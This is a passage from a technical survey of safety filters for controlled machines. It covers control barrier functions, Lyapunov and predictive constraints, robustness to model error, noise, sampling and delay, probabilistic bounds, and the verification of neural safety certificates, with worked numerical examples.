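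The margin can be much narrower. In an aircraft example with a roll-rate limit, the active mode becomes unstable at σ = 1.018, and its phase margin is 2.9°, compared with about 73° for the nominal loop. Safety requires σ ≥ 1, so the filter preserves both safety and stability only if its correction is exact or less than 1.8% too strong. A redesigned nominal controller raises the upper limit on σ to 16.6.

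Such a redesign also has drawbacks. In the two-variable example, a new controller raises the limit from 1.294 to 6.2, but the unfiltered loop's oscillations then decay at 0.14 per second instead of 0.35, and the delay margin falls from 1.50 to 1.18 seconds.

The preprint also claims that the whole loop converges from every starting state whenever the active mode is stable. It attributes this to Mestres and colleagues, but their theorem also requires that A₀Ã have no negative real eigenvalue. The limit cycle that Kiss and colleagues found with three state variables is a counterexample. The safety result and the margins calculated for the active mode are still correct.

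Global convergence is still proved for ranges of σ over which the same function decreases in the nominal mode and in the active mode at both ends of the range. The preprint gives a test for such ranges and a method for designing controllers that achieve a chosen range. For the aircraft, this proves global convergence up to σ = 1.015 with the original controller and up to σ = 2 with the redesigned one. For σ between 2 and 16.6, the preprint proves only that the active mode is stable. The preprint's phase and delay margins do not prove that the switching loop converges either.

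### Adding a Lyapunov constraint to the filter

The filter can also enforce convergence directly, through a second inequality that makes a Lyapunov function decrease, but this inequality often conflicts with the barrier condition. For the robot with its target at the origin and a round obstacle in its way, let V = ½‖x‖² and require V̇ ≤ −V. At (3, 0), directly behind the obstacle, the Lyapunov condition requires the robot to approach the target at 1.5 m/s or more, while the barrier condition forbids any approach. Both conditions can hold further round the obstacle, but the robot needs a speed of at least 12.9 m/s at ten degrees from (3, 0) and 129 m/s at one degree.

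If commands are unlimited, the two conditions can conflict only where the command that lowers V fastest points opposite to the one that raises h fastest. Machines with a single command have only two directions, so conflicts are common. A different V would not remove the conflict around a bounded obstacle, because if both conditions were strictly compatible everywhere, a continuous controller could reach the target from every safe state, which is impossible around such an obstacle.

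The conditions are compatible for the same robot in a convex room without obstacles. The velocity −x/2 gives V̇ = −V and satisfies the barrier condition for every wall if γ is at least ½. They are also compatible for any machine if the safe set is the set of states where V is below some level, since a falling V keeps the machine in that set. But this set may be small, and Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* that a suitable V for a large region is hard to find when the system is nonlinear and has many state variables.

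When the Lyapunov and barrier conditions conflict, the usual remedy is to relax the Lyapunov condition, as Ames and colleagues did in 2017. The filter requires V̇ ≤ −V + δ and adds a penalty ½pδ² to its objective, while the barrier condition stays strict. The robot still stops at (3, 0), but the penalty helps at nearby states. With the nominal velocity (−x₁, −6x₂), which made (3, 0) a stable trap, a robot on either side of that point slides away from it if the penalty weight p is above ⅓.

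The relaxation also removes the proof that the robot converges to the target on open ground. If the policy always proposes to drive away from the target at 1 m/s, the robot settles at a distance of ∛(2/p) metres, where the penalty and the policy balance. This is 12.6 cm for p = 1,000, and a thousandfold increase in p brings the robot only ten times closer. Mestres and colleagues note that Tan and Dimarogonas found a different set of undesired equilibria in filters with a Lyapunov constraint and proved convergence only for states near the target.

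### Predictive filters with a falling cost

Moving round an obstacle may temporarily increase the distance to the target. A predictive filter can allow this because it can require the cost of a whole plan to fall, instead of the current distance. Milios and colleagues define this cost as

J = ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N)

where ℓ is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it, and V_f is a cost for the plan's final state. The filter accepts only safe plans with a cost of at most J_B, and among them it picks the one whose first command is closest to the policy's. If the accepted plan has the cost J*, the bound for the next step is

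J_B = J* − ζℓ(x, u)

where x is the current state, u is the command applied, and ζ lies between a positive minimum and 1.

A plan that meets this bound always exists. The shifted plan omits the first term ℓ(x, u), and the designer chooses V_f so that the terminal controller's extra step does not raise the total. The shifted plan's total is therefore at most J* − ℓ(x, u). Since J is never negative and falls by at least ζℓ(x, u) at each step, these decreases have a finite sum. It follows that ℓ tends to zero and the state converges. The argument holds for every policy, provided the model is exact and a plan exists at the start.

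In a simple example, a cart starts 3 m from a mark and can move up to 1 m per step. ℓ is the squared distance to the mark, and every ten-step plan must end at the mark. The plan with the smallest sum of ℓ visits 3, 2, 1 and 0 m, for a total of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If the first bound on this total is also 14, the filter must move the cart to 2 m whatever the policy proposes. With ζ = 0.1, the next bound is 13.1, but the smallest possible total from 2 m is only 5. If the policy then proposes to move away from the mark, the filter allows the cart to move back as far as 2.53 m.

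Milios and colleagues call this guarantee bounded convergence. The state converges, and its distance from the target stays within a limit that shrinks with the initial distance. But the system may reach the target and then leave it again. If the cart goes straight to the mark and each accepted plan uses up its bound, 12.6 remains on arrival, which is enough for the policy to take the cart back beyond 2 m.

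Asymptotic stability requires a bound that depends on the current state. Milios and colleagues obtain one by setting J_B to the cost of a stored backup plan. Inside the terminal set, the plan's cost cannot exceed V_f(x), which is zero at the target, so a system that has reached the target must stay there. This version requires the target to lie in the interior of the terminal set, which rules out the cart's single-point terminal set. With a horizon of one step, the cost constraint becomes an ordinary Lyapunov constraint, and the filter can handle few states outside the terminal set.

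They demonstrate the method on a simulated car whose driver changes lanes twice while the filter makes the car converge to a planned path. The model has six state variables and is linearised at 10 m/s, and the filter plans 30 steps of 0.02 seconds ahead. The filter guarantees bounded convergence to the path, provided the car can follow it while staying clear of its limits. The first bound equals the lowest possible cost, so the driver cannot influence the first step. After that, the filter may set ζ as low as 0.1, which leaves the driver at least 90% of the last step's cost as room to deviate. This room shrinks as the car approaches the path.

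### Optimising the controller with the filter in the loop

Designers can also leave the filter's constraints unchanged and look for a nominal controller that works well with them. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate the filtered system from many starting states and adjust the controller to bring the trajectories closer to the target. They also adjust the filter's gain and the weights that determine which correction it applies, at the same time as the controller.

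For the robot behind the obstacle, with nominal velocity (−x₁, −kx₂), the point (3, 0) is a stable equilibrium where the robot can get stuck if k is above 3, and a saddle if k is below 3. At k = 6, the designer can also turn this point into a saddle by changing the filter's weights so that it penalizes sideways corrections less than half as much as forward ones.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee is narrower than their optimisation objective. They prove that, for linear plants and linear nominal controllers, every update preserves the stability of the nominal loop if training starts from a stabilising controller. The filter is inactive near the target, so the target stays asymptotically stable for the filtered system, and the designer can stop training at any point without losing this property. The filter also keeps the safe set invariant throughout. The theorem does not show that training removes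 stable undesired equilibria or that the system converges from every safe state, although the optimised controllers did eliminate such equilibria in simulations with obstacles.

A designer can also train a neural network on the simulated cost, but the stability constraint is a matrix inequality for linear controllers. To guarantee stability with the network, the designer would need a verified Lyapunov function for its closed loop.

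### What the policy loses

With ζ = 1 and the lowest possible starting bound, the predictive filter accepts only optimal plans, and the policy has no influence. A lower ζ or a higher starting bound gives the policy more freedom, but the system may take longer to converge. Milios and colleagues suggest matching the requirement to the task. Constraint satisfaction may be enough while engineers collect data. Bounded convergence brings a system back for the next trial, and lane keeping may require asymptotic stability.

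The policy may also be right not to converge. Suppose the cart's policy stops 2 m from the mark because its camera shows a person in the way, but the filter's model does not include that person. An ordinary safety filter would let the cart wait. With ζ = 0.1 and a starting bound of 14, the filter that enforces convergence would let it wait for at most 11 steps, then move it towards the person.

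## Model error, disturbances, sampling and noise

Most invariance proofs for safety filters assume that the model is exact, that the filter knows the state, and that each command takes effect the moment the filter computes it. Real machines never fully meet these conditions. If a designer can bound the error, a margin in the filter's condition usually compensates for it, and the guarantee covers the original safe set or a slightly larger one. If the error is random and unbounded, the filter can guarantee only a probability of staying safe, which falls the longer the machine runs.

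### Bounded disturbances

Suppose an unknown disturbance w, such as the pull of a slope, adds to the command, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + w) with ‖w‖ ≤ w̄. The disturbance can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖w̄. A robust barrier condition sets this amount aside:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − ‖L_g h(x)‖w̄ ≥ −α(h(x))

A command that satisfies the tightened condition also satisfies the ordinary condition under every disturbance up to w̄, so the original set stays forward invariant. If the disturbance acts directly on the state instead of through the actuators, ‖∇h(x)‖ replaces ‖L_g h(x)‖.

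The actuators must be able to deliver the margin. Consider the vehicle that can brake at up to 2 m/s², with the barrier h = d − v²/4. If a slope can reduce its deceleration by up to 0.4 m/s², the condition on the boundary becomes u ≤ −2.4, which the brakes cannot meet. With the worst-case barrier from the reachability example, h = d − v²/3.2, the robust condition on the boundary is u ≤ −2, which the brakes can just meet.

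The robust condition also requires the designer to know w̄. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) describes a guarantee that does not require w̄ and weakens gradually as the disturbance grows. A set is input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant, where the enlargement increases with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. The idea comes from input-to-state stability, the corresponding property for convergence.

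An ordinary barrier condition does not ensure this. In one of their examples, the state x follows ẋ = −x + x²u and must stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x decays to zero, so this controller is safe. But a constant disturbance of 1 added to u drives x from 2 to infinity in 0.7 seconds, because the disturbance is multiplied by x².

Kolathaya and Ames add a term that grows with the square of this leverage. With a linear α and a design parameter ε > 0, the condition becomes

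L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −γh(x) + ε‖L_g h(x)‖²

Under a disturbance of at most w̄, it follows that

ḣ ≥ −γh + ε‖L_g h‖² − ‖L_g h‖w̄ ≥ −γh − w̄²/(4ε)

The second inequality comes from completing the square. Its right-hand side is zero at h = −w̄²/(4εγ), so the set h ≥ −w̄²/(4εγ) is forward invariant. The filter does not use w̄. In the example, with all constants equal to 1, the larger set is x ≤ 2.25. The bound is loose here because the controller u = −x² decreases x by 14 per second at x = 2, even with the disturbance.

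A robot that must not cross a line illustrates the size of the larger set. The robot is a distance d from the line and approaches it at a commanded speed u, to which wheel slip can add up to 0.2 m/s. With h = d and γ = 1 per second, the ordinary filter allows u ≤ d, and the robot can end up 0.2 m past the line, where the filter's command to reverse cancels the slip. With ε = 0.1, the filter allows u ≤ d − 0.1, and the robot can get 0.1 m past the line, exactly the distance the formula gives (0.04/0.4 = 0.1). A designer who later learns the size of the slip can move the line 0.1 m closer to the robot to compensate.

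The theorem applies only if the larger set lies within the region where commands the machine can deliver are enough for h to satisfy the condition. If the barrier already relies on full braking, there is no such region outside the safe set, so the extra term does not help.

### Error bounds for learned models

When the model is learned from data, its error takes the place of the disturbance. Let ē(x) be a bound on the error in L_f h at state x. The filter subtracts ē(x) from the left-hand side of the barrier condition, and the invariance proof holds wherever the bound is correct. If g is also uncertain, stronger commands have more uncertain effects, so the margin includes a term proportional to ‖u‖. With this term, the filter's optimization problem is still convex but is no longer a quadratic program.

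One source of ē(x) is a Lipschitz constant for the unknown part of the model. Suppose brake tests show that the vehicle loses 0.1 m/s² of braking at 2 m/s and 0.3 m/s² at 4 m/s, and the designer assumes that the loss changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 3 m/s the loss is then at most 0.3 m/s², because it can exceed the value measured at 2 m/s by at most 0.2 m/s². At 6 m/s it could be as much as 0.7 m/s². If the brakes fade sharply above 5 m/s, the real loss could be larger, even though both measurements agree with the assumption. A finite number of measurements can show that a Lipschitz constant is too small but not that it is large enough.

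Gaussian process regression returns a prediction and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state, and the filter uses the bound βσ(x) as its margin. The margin grows with distance from the data, so the filter interferes little in states near the data. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer must supply a prior mean, a noise model, and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two states are related.

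With β = 2, the bound holds with a probability of about 95% at any one state, but a trajectory passes through thousands of states. An invariance proof therefore needs a β for which the bound holds at all states at once with high probability. Theorems that supply such a β assume a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, as measured by the kernel, and the designer has to choose that limit. The resulting guarantee covers the whole run, like the one for the predictive filter with a learned model.

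The wrong kernel can make the bound much too narrow. Suppose the designer's prior standard deviation for the loss of braking is 0.5 m/s², and there is one exact measurement, at 4 m/s. With a common kernel, the standard deviation at 5 m/s is 0.24 m/s² if the length scale is 2 m/s, but only 0.05 m/s² if it is 10 m/s. Once the designer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, σ(x) depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on their values, so a measurement far from the prediction does not widen the bound unless the designer refits the kernel.

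The filter most needs accurate error bounds near the edge of the safe set, but data are scarce there because collecting them is dangerous and the filter keeps the machine away. If the bound correctly grows there, the filter becomes cautious or finds no admissible command. The data may also lack a variable that matters. A vehicle tested only on dry roads has plenty of measurements at every speed, so σ(x) is small everywhere, but the bound is wrong on a wet road.

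For neural network models, Schoellig and colleagues list error bounds derived from regularity properties such as Lipschitz constants, and uncertainty estimates from approximate Bayesian methods. The error bounds need the same kind of assumption as the brake tests. The uncertainty estimates can guide a filter, but they are not proven bounds.

### Filtering an uncertain state

Suppose the sensors place the vehicle 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with errors of up to 0.3 m and 0.2 m/s. A conservative filter enforces the barrier condition at every state consistent with the measurement. With the barrier h = d − v²/4 and γ = 1 per second, the condition is strictest at 4.7 m and 4.2 m/s, so the filter brakes at 1.86 m/s² instead of the 1.5 m/s² needed at the measured state.

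Measurement-robust CBFs replace the search over possible states with one inequality at the estimate x̂. Let e bound the estimation error, let A be a Lipschitz constant for L_f h + α(h), and let B be one for L_g h. The condition

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − (A + B‖u‖)e ≥ 0

implies the ordinary one at the true state. The bound e may vary with the state, which helps when a sensor is precise in some places and poor in others. But if Be exceeds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, a stronger command costs more margin than it gains. If zero command then fails the condition, every command does. Rober and colleagues point out that beyond a certain estimation error no measurement-robust CBF exists. They describe another robust CBF that exists whenever an ordinary one does, but assumes the same worst-case error everywhere. Under large errors it guarantees only an inflated version of the safe set.

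Safety does not always require a command that provably works from every state that fits the measurement. If the sensors place the vehicle at 4.5 m, it might be at 4.2 m and moving at 4.2 m/s. It would then need 4.41 m to stop, so no command meets the requirement. But full braking is the best command from every one of these states, so it will save the vehicle if any command can.

Rober and colleagues' GUARDIAN applies this argument to machines that estimate their state with a neural network. An attacker may alter each sensor value, such as a pixel, by up to ε. At every step, verification software computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output for all inputs within ε of the one it received. Widening these bounds by the network's error on unaltered inputs gives a box that contains the true state. The filter then applies an ordinary reachability filter's test, based on the value function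 V, to every state in the box. If the policy's command fails the test for any of these states, the filter replaces it with the command whose worst case over the box is best.

They prove that choosing a single command for all the states in the box keeps the largest safe set invariant if, near the boundary, one direction of command raises V for all of those states. The extreme command in that direction is at least as good for the true state as the one a filter with perfect information would choose. The assumption fails for a car heading for a pole if the box contains some positions from which it should swerve left and others from which it should swerve right. Engineers can check in advance whether a common direction exists near the boundary, but they can check only at runtime whether the box is small enough. The proof also assumes that the bound on the network's error on unaltered inputs holds.

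In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s while a network estimated its position from 8 × 16 pixel images. An attack with ε = 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but with GUARDIAN the aircraft stayed on. So did 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the filter's information. For about 3 m of the run, the box extended beyond the safe set, and the filter applied full rudder. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute.

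Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-based filters on a system with one state variable. With a measurement error of up to 0.1, the measurement-robust CBF and the robust CBF kept the system safe but were more conservative than GUARDIAN, and an adaptive version of the robust CBF violated the constraint. When they doubled the error, GUARDIAN still kept the system safe, but the measurement-robust filter's optimisation failed and the other two filters guaranteed only that the state would stay within inflated sets. The test favours GUARDIAN, because with one state and one command the safe direction is obvious unless the box reaches both ends of the allowed interval.

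The positions of other objects are uncertain too. In *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, Matias and Silvestre (2026) compute a set guaranteed to contain each obstacle, given bounds on its inputs and on the measurement noise. They project this set forward until the next measurement and turn the moving set into a barrier function. The method assumes that the obstacles have linear dynamics, and they tested it in simulation.

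### What happens between samples

A digital filter checks its condition once per cycle and holds the command until the next cycle. At 4 m/s, a hold of 0.1 seconds lowers h by 0.4 m if the vehicle coasts and by 0.61 m if it accelerates at 1 m/s². The Simplex switching rule uses the 0.61 m figure as its margin.

The danger depends on the gain γ. At 4 m/s, the continuous-time condition permits an acceleration of 1 m/s² when γh ≥ 6 m/s. With γ = 1, h must be at least 6 m, so its fall during the hold does no harm. With γ = 10, h can be as low as 0.6 m, and the vehicle can end the hold at h = −0.0075 m, which is 7.5 mm too little room to stop. With γ = 20, it can end the hold at h = −0.31 m and hit the wall at 1.1 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

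Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive margins that restore the continuous-time guarantee. Let T be the length of the hold and η a non-negative bound on how fast ḣ can decrease during it. In the sign convention where h is non-negative on the safe set, one of their conditions reads

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −(s/T)h(x_k) + ½Tη, with 0 < s ≤ 1

At a time τ into the hold, integrating twice gives

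h ≥ h(x_k) + τḣ(x_k, u_k) − ½τ²η ≥ (1 − sτ/T)h(x_k) + ½τ(T − τ)η

Both terms on the right are non-negative for τ between 0 and T, so h stays non-negative throughout the hold.

For the vehicle, ḣ = −v(1 + u/2) decreases at the rate u(1 + u/2), which is at most 1.5 m/s² for accelerations between −2 and 1 m/s². With T = 0.1 seconds, the margin ½Tη is 0.075 m/s. With s = 1, the filter requires h to stop falling at 7.5 mm, which is also how far the filter without a margin overshot at γ = 10. Below 7.5 mm no command meets the condition, because even full braking only holds h constant. Full braking is still safe there, but the designer has to specify it.

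A cruder margin is a bound on how far the state can move during the hold, multiplied by Lipschitz constants. For the vehicle at speeds up to 4 m/s and a gain of 1 per second, Breeden and colleagues' improved version of this margin is about 1.9 m/s, so the filter would keep 1.9 m of h in reserve. With the margin based on η, the reserve is 7.5 cm at the same gain. Breeden and colleagues prove that the η margin is always at most half the Lipschitz margin. Both margins shrink if the designer computes the constants only for states the machine can reach within one hold.

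Later filters bound different quantities. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) constrains the predicted value of h at the next sample and adds a margin for the time between samples. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) uses Taylor expansions to bound h between samples, including for constraints that the command affects only through higher derivatives. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations and proves that an expanded set stays invariant if the error from holding the command is small enough, which fast sampling can ensure.

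### Delay

Commands may also take effect late. If the delay is 0.25 seconds, a vehicle 5 m from the wall and coasting at 4 m/s will be 4 m away when the next command reaches the brakes. A filter that evaluates its condition at 5 m would command braking of 1.5 m/s², but the vehicle will need full braking by the time that command takes effect.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) has the filter predict the state at the moment its command will take effect. The filter simulates the model over the delay, using the commands already sent but not yet in effect, and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. If the model is exact and the delay is known, the predicted state follows the delay-free equation of motion, and the usual invariance proof applies to it. The machine must still be safe during the first 0.25 seconds, when the filter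 cannot influence it.

An error in the assumed delay causes an error in the predicted state. If the designer assumes 0.2 seconds, the prediction for the coasting vehicle is 0.2 m off. Kiss, Daş and colleagues treat the effect on the filter's output as a bounded disturbance and add a margin to the barrier condition. The margin decays exponentially as h grows, so it affects the policy mainly near the boundary. They estimate the disturbance's size from the prediction error and the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the filter. Since the margin is part of the filter, changing it can change the disturbance it has to cover.

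*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) addresses both input delay and sampling with a filter that simulates a backup policy. The simulation updates the backup command only at the sampling times, so the safe set already accounts for the command being held between samples.

### The probability of leaving the safe set

Engineers often model wind or rough ground as Gaussian noise, which has no largest value, so no finite margin covers every case. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, bound the probability that the machine leaves the safe set within K steps. Suppose independent random disturbances from the same distribution act on the state at each step, h never exceeds M, and the filter ensures that

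E[h(x_(k+1)) | x_k] ≥ a·h(x_k), with 0 < a < 1

The expected next value of h is thus at least a times the current one. To derive the bound, follow the quantity

W_k = 1 − (h(x_k)/M)·a^(K−k)

1. For k from 0 to K, W_k is never negative, because h ≤ M and a < 1.
2. If the machine is outside the safe set, h is negative and W_k is greater than 1.
3. By the filter's condition, E[W_(k+1) | x_k] ≤ 1 − (a·h(x_k)/M)·a^(K−k−1) = W_k, so W does not rise on average.

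A random quantity that does not rise on average is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale exceeds 1 at some time with a probability of at most W_0. The reason is that if one stops each run as soon as W exceeds 1, the average value of W at the end is still at most W_0. Every run that exceeded 1 contributes more than 1 to this average, and no run contributes less than zero, so the fraction that exceeded 1 cannot be larger than W_0. Therefore

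P(the machine leaves the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x_0)/M)·a^K

With h(x_0)/M = 0.99 and a = 0.9999, the bound is about 10% for 1,000 steps and 64% for 10,000. At ten steps per second, these runs last less than two minutes and about 17 minutes. To keep the bound below 1% for an hour, even from the safest starting state, a would have to be within 0.0000003 of 1.

The noise limits how close to 1 the designer can set a. In the simplest example by Cosner and colleagues, the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, and h = 1 − x². If the noise has standard deviation σ, even a command that aims at the centre gives an expected next value of h of 1 − σ², so a cannot exceed 1 − σ². The value a = 0.9999 corresponds to σ = 0.01, one hundredth of the distance from the centre to the edge.

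Approximating the noise as a continuous diffusion gives an estimate of the true probability in this example. The nominal controller always pushes the state outward, and the filter corrects it only as much as the condition requires. Starting from x = 0.1, the state has about a 0.4% probability of leaving the safe set within 1,000 steps and about a 55% probability within 10,000 steps. The 10% bound is therefore much too pessimistic for 1,000 steps, while the 64% bound for 10,000 steps is roughly right.

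The bound is loose because it uses only the average of h. A machine that stays at h = M, but at each step has a chance of 1 − a of jumping just outside the safe set, satisfies the same condition, and for this machine the bound is essentially exact. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses Freedman's inequality, which also takes into account how far h can jump in one step and how much it varies. The derivation from Ville's inequality also requires h to have an upper limit M, and the distance from a wall has no such limit. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) generalises the supermartingale construction beyond the bounded functions that earlier work mainly used.

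A filter can also fail to enforce the condition if, for convenience, it evaluates h at the expected next state instead of computing the expected value of h. For a concave h, the first value is at least as large as the second. With h = 1 − x², the difference is σ². Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction for this gap. They tested the corrected filter on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk 7 m along a path 1 m wide, with noise estimates from 15 minutes of walking. In 50 runs per controller, the corrected filter had fewer and smaller violations than an ordinary discrete-time filter, but it did not eliminate them.

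### Why the horizon has to be finite

If, from every state in the safe set, noise has a probability of at least p > 0 of pushing the system out in the next step, then the probability of staying in the set for K steps is at most (1 − p)^K. This tends to zero as K grows, however small p is. Cosner and colleagues note that this happens in bounded sets under unbounded disturbances, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs.

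There are exceptions. If the noise fades towards the boundary, as when it multiplies a positive quantity by a random positive factor, the state may never cross. If the safe set is unbounded and the machine moves steadily away from danger, the chance of an exit can shrink fast enough over time to leave a positive probability of staying safe forever. That probability is still below one, because a large disturbance may come before the machine has moved far enough away.

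### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from past errors, without a kernel, a Lipschitz constant or a noise distribution. The designer runs the machine n times, records the largest prediction error in each run, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The largest error in the next run stays within the bound with at least 95% probability, because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If the filter uses this bound as its margin, the ordinary robust invariance proof applies to that run as long as the bound holds.

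Calibrating on the largest error of each run matters because a bound calibrated on single-step errors would hold with 95% probability at each step, and would almost certainly fail at some steps in a run of 1,000. Strict guarantees need many runs, at least 999 for δ = 0.1%.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run would be equally likely in any order. A change of road surface, policy or filter can violate it. Setting the margin from the calibration runs is therefore circular, because a new margin changes how the machine moves and hence which errors occur. To avoid this, the designer can fix the margin first and use the calibration runs only to test whether it was large enough.

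The guaranteed probability is also an average over conditions. If one run in ten takes place in rain, a 95% bound could hold in every dry run and fail in half of the rainy ones. A designer who needs 95% in the rain has to calibrate separately on rainy runs.

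## Learned certificates and how they are verified

The filters described so far rely on a certificate or safe set derived by hand, computed on a grid or obtained from a backup policy. Sum-of-squares programming requires polynomial models, and grids are rarely practical beyond about five dimensions. A neural network can represent a certificate for almost any model, and training one requires little more than sampled states and the equation of motion. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) notes that neural CBFs are easier to design and scale better, but lose the guarantee of correctness. To recover that guarantee, the designer needs to verify the certificate by proving that its inequalities hold at every state of a region.

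All trajectories of the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ converge to the origin, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with two layers of eight neurons and verified that it meets the Lyapunov conditions on the square [−10, 10]². A polynomial may still be enough on a bounded region, and an older tool, FOSSIL, certified one on the same square in about 12 seconds. On a square ten times as wide, FOSSIL timed out after an hour, while Hyperlyve took 19 seconds.

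### What the training loss measures

To train a neural CBF h, Yang and Sibai collect states labelled safe or unsafe, and pairs of states and commands that lead from one safe state to another. Without its weighting factors, their loss is

Σ_safe max(0, ε − h(x)) + Σ_unsafe max(0, ε + h(x)) + Σ_pairs max(0, ε − ḣ(x, u) − αh(x))

where ε is a small margin that may differ between the three sums. If the loss is zero, h has the right sign at every labelled state and meets the barrier condition at every sampled pair. Between the samples, the network can take any value. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, trained networks for four tasks, and before further correction each of them classified some forbidden states as safe.

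Very dense sampling could prove the inequality between samples as well. Suppose the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 at every sample, and its left-hand side changes by at most 0.1 when each state variable changes by at most 0.01. Samples spaced 0.02 apart along each axis then prove it everywhere. This takes 50 samples per unit of length on each axis, which is 2,500 samples for a unit square but about 16 billion for a six-dimensional unit cube. The number of samples grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for a grid.

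The labels can also be wrong. For requirements that are hard to write down, such as not tailgating, Yang and Sibai train a classifier to infer the unsafe states from expert demonstrations. In four simulated tasks, the resulting filters performed about as well as filters trained with the true labels. Verifying the barrier condition would not correct a mistake by the classifier, because a set can be invariant and still contain states the experts would have avoided.

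### Train, search, retrain, verify

Most methods use the failures of one candidate to train the next, a procedure called counterexample-guided synthesis. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, apply it to a value network V in discrete time. With the sign convention that V ≥ 0 means safe, they need two conditions at every state x:

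- If V(x) ≥ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
- If V(x) ≥ 0, then V is also non-negative at the next state under a fixed backup policy.

One cycle goes as follows.

1. Train V on sampled states.
2. Search for a counterexample, a state that violates one of the conditions. A common method starts from several states and moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Add the counterexamples to the data and retrain.
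4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds.
5. Run a verifier. It may prove both conditions, return a counterexample that the search missed, or run out of time.

Suppose training has produced V = d − v²/5 for the vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s², whose true stopping distance is v²/4. At 3.2 m from the wall and 4 m/s, V is zero, so the network classifies the state as safe. After half a second of full braking, the vehicle is at 1.45 m and 3 m/s, where V = −0.35. The first state is therefore a counterexample, and retraining should lower V there.

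Repeated corrections of this kind can shrink the safe set until it is empty. A network that is negative everywhere meets both conditions because no state has V ≥ 0, but a filter built on it has no safe state to start from. Verification results are therefore of little use without the size of the verified set.

### A bound worked out by hand

A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

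h(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Let h(x) = 1 − |x|, so the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the system follows ẋ = −x under its controller. The verifier must prove that ḣ + h ≥ 0 for all x between −0.5 and 1. The left-hand side equals 1 everywhere, but the verifier is not given this value.

Interval arithmetic replaces every quantity with its range. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so h ≥ −0.5. Each neuron's slope has a magnitude between 0 and 1, and the two have opposite signs, so the slope of h lies between −1 and 1. The velocity lies between −1 and 0.5, so ḣ, the product of slope and velocity, is at least −1. Adding the two bounds gives ḣ + h ≥ −1.5, which is too loose to verify the certificate because it combines worst-case values that never occur together.

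Splitting the interval at zero helps:

- From 0 to 1, the slope is −1 and the velocity is at most 0. Hence ḣ ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0, and the sum is at least 0.
- From −0.5 to 0, the slope is 1 and the velocity is at least 0. Hence ḣ ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0.5, and the sum is at least 0.5.

This proves the inequality on both halves. At x = 0 the slope does not exist, but the machine is at rest there, so ḣ is zero.

Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve each neuron's dependence on x. If a neuron's input y can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l). On the unsplit interval, this bounds the first neuron by (2x + 1)/3 and the second by (1 − x)/3, so h ≥ (1 − x)/3. This raises the lower bound on h from −0.5 to 0, its true minimum.

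### How verifiers cover every state

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, automate this calculation. They pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer and derive similar bounds for its gradient. They replace the equation of motion with a linear approximation that has a proven error bound. They then divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. If the bounds prove the barrier condition on a simplex, it needs no further checking, and if they prove a violation, the certificate is invalid. Otherwise the program cuts the simplex across its longest edge and checks the pieces. Most cuts occur where h or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds higher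 derivatives, so each calculation takes more computation but fewer pieces are needed.

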